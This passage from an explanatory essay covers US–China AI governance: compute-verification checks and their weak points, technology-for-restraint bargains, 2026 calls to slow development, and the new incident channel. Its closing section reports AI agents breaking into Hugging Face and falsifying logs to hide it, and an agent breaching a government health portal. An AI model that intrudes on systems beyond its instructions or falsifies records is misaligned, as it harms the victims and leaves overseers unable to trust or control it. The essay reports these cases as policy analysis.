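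Other proposals would reveal less but also prove less. One is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a distant server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can't make it seem closer than it is, because the signal can't be sped up. Another proposal is to put a device on the cables between chips. This could help distinguish training from serving customers, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging results. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, since much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it would for customers.

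| Check | What the inspector learns | What else might leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size of the site | Little that rivals can't already see | In use |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Little, unless the software has a back door | Nvidia has built optional software |
| Recording traffic between chips | Whether many chips are training one model | The model's size and perhaps its design | Needs development and hostile testing |
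| Repeating random parts of training | Whether the developer described its training honestly | Weights and methods, if the seal fails | Parts tested on small models |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know about cheating | Anything else the employees know | Needs no new technology |

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually combine six largely independent approaches to verification, some based on chips, some on separate devices and some on people. But they warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies. Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work on verification promising, which is fair, but it has not yet produced a working system.

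Hostile testing matters because the state under inspection has full physical access to its own data centres. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a machine and used less than $1,000 of equipment to defeat security features in current Intel and AMD processors.

Even a modest check can arouse suspicion. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing compulsory location checks on exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Nvidia said they did not. The regulator feared, much as Khrushchev had in 1955, that a promise of transparency was a cover for spying.

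### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A laggard might accept limits more readily if it got something in exchange. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models a race between two countries in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and they can receive this help.

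Paying the laggard to stay out of the race works less well than sharing discoveries with it. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard knows this from the start. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the deal.

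When the stakes are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. As a simplified example, suppose winning is worth 100, and sharing the technology gives the laggard 20 and takes 10 from the leader. If the laggard would have a 5% chance of winning a race, the leader loses only 5 on average by racing and won't give up 10 to avoid it. If the laggard's chance is 40%, it won't give up an expected 40 in return for 20. Both gain from a deal when the chance is between 10% and 20%. The risk of a disaster during the race would widen this range.

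Stafford and Trager find that such bargains can survive imperfect monitoring. A leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, which limits what it gains by cheating. This limit is weaker for AI, because a developer can use a secret model to speed up its own research. The shared technology can also help the laggard more than the leader intends. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

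The United States and China do not seem close to such a bargain. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model, that belief could make the laggard refuse even a generous offer.

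### The calls to slow down in 2026

American companies have gone further in public than their government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

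Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. How much competitors learn from the evaluators about unreleased models will depend on what the evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and whether the company can dismiss them for reporting bad news.

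An American AI company can also admit an American evaluator more easily than a foreign inspector, because it can make the evaluator sign a contract and sue if secrets get out. But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe a report from evaluators whom Anthropic or OpenAI had admitted on its own terms. The evaluators could therefore help American companies trust one another without doing much to build trust between the United States and China.

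Fudenberg and Koh's model shows another difficulty when one company is ahead. In its slower equilibrium, a follower keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. The leader can therefore lose its advantage by slowing down, and a company may accept that loss more easily than a government would.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

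The American and Chinese governments first discussed AI's dangers at a high level in November 2023, in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. That November, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

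The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which agree on almost everything except the dialogue's name. The American version calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue".

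When the channel was announced in September, the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had been launched and that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The channel itself was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

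None of this limits what either country may build or lets one inspect the other. McGuire thinks the relationship may not support much more. The Cold War rivals also started with communication. They set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents, a year before they limited any missiles.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

The channel may be most useful when an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer without instructions from any government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this was a likely reason for one country to notify the other. Such a break-in has already happened between companies. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

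If American AI agents falsified logs inside a Chinese laboratory, as a human spy would, Chinese investigators could easily and wrongly conclude that American intelligence had sent them. The mistake would be more dangerous under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because both governments would expect sabotage to begin with small, deniable intrusions.

A quick message through the channel could prevent this, but the American government would first have to know about the intrusion. Triolo says both countries would need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, an agreed threshold for telling the other side, and probably technical staff to run the system.

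The government that receives the message must then decide whether to believe it, since a state whose spies had been caught could also blame a runaway agent. The agent's full records would be better evidence than a denial, but they might also show how the agent worked and which weaknesses it had found, so the company that built it would have good reason to withhold them.
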